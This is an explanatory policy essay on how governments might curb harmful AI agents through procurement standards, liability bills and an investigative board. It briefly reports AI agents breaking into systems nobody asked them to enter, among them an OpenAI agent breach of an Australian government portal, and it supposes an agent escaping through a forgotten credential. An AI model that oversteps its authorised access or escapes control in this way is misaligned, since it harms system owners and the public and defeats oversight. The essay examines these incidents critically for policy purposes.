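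Procurement conditions are easier to introduce, because the government only has to decide what it will buy. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to write security standards for AI agents, including tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The government is already finishing similar rules that will require contractors handling sensitive data to meet NIST standards and report breaches within 72 hours (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

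If Pumpworks sells to federal agencies, it may find it cheaper to build one secure assistant for all its customers, and the water utility would benefit without negotiating. If it sells only to local utilities, federal procurement conditions would not affect it. These conditions therefore work best on large suppliers, which are also most able to afford the extra work.

Liability instead leaves companies to decide how to prevent harm and makes them pay if they fail. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The existing computer crime law requires intent, but in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break in.

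Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, thinks existing law can do more. He told the December hearing that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, so the law can require them to take reasonable care. His argument is persuasive for civil claims about careless testing, but less so for criminal charges, which usually require more than carelessness.

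In the £2 million example, liability would change the firm's decision if it expected to compensate more than a third of other people's losses, because its own £1 million loss plus a third of their £3 million equals the cost of the measure. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the firm would expect to lose £1.3 million and would still decline the measure. Victims of a cyberattack often can't prove whose product let the intruder in, and a small supplier may go bankrupt before it pays. A revised EU product liability law makes some claims easier and covers software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. It protects individuals, so a resident harmed by contaminated water might be able to claim, but the utility could not recover its own business losses.

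The last proposal, from Senator Ed Markey, would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the power to summon witnesses, but would not require companies to change their products. The board would examine AI-driven attacks on federal systems and critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, without assigning legal fault (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A separate bill from November has a similar aim (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board could not summon witnesses, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

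The case for such a board is that AI companies largely control what the public learns about their own incidents. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and the Australian prime minister said that the company told the government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. A 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened the delay in telling the government but not the delay in discovering the breach, because the 72 hours begin only when a company realises what has happened. An investigator could examine why OpenAI took two months to notice.

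A board that does not assign blame may get franker answers, as air accident investigators often do, but it can't compensate victims or force anyone to follow its advice. Its findings could still improve other rules. If it found that an agent had escaped through a forgotten credential, for instance, NIST and ETSI could add a check for forgotten credentials to their standards, which would give auditors another test with a clear result.
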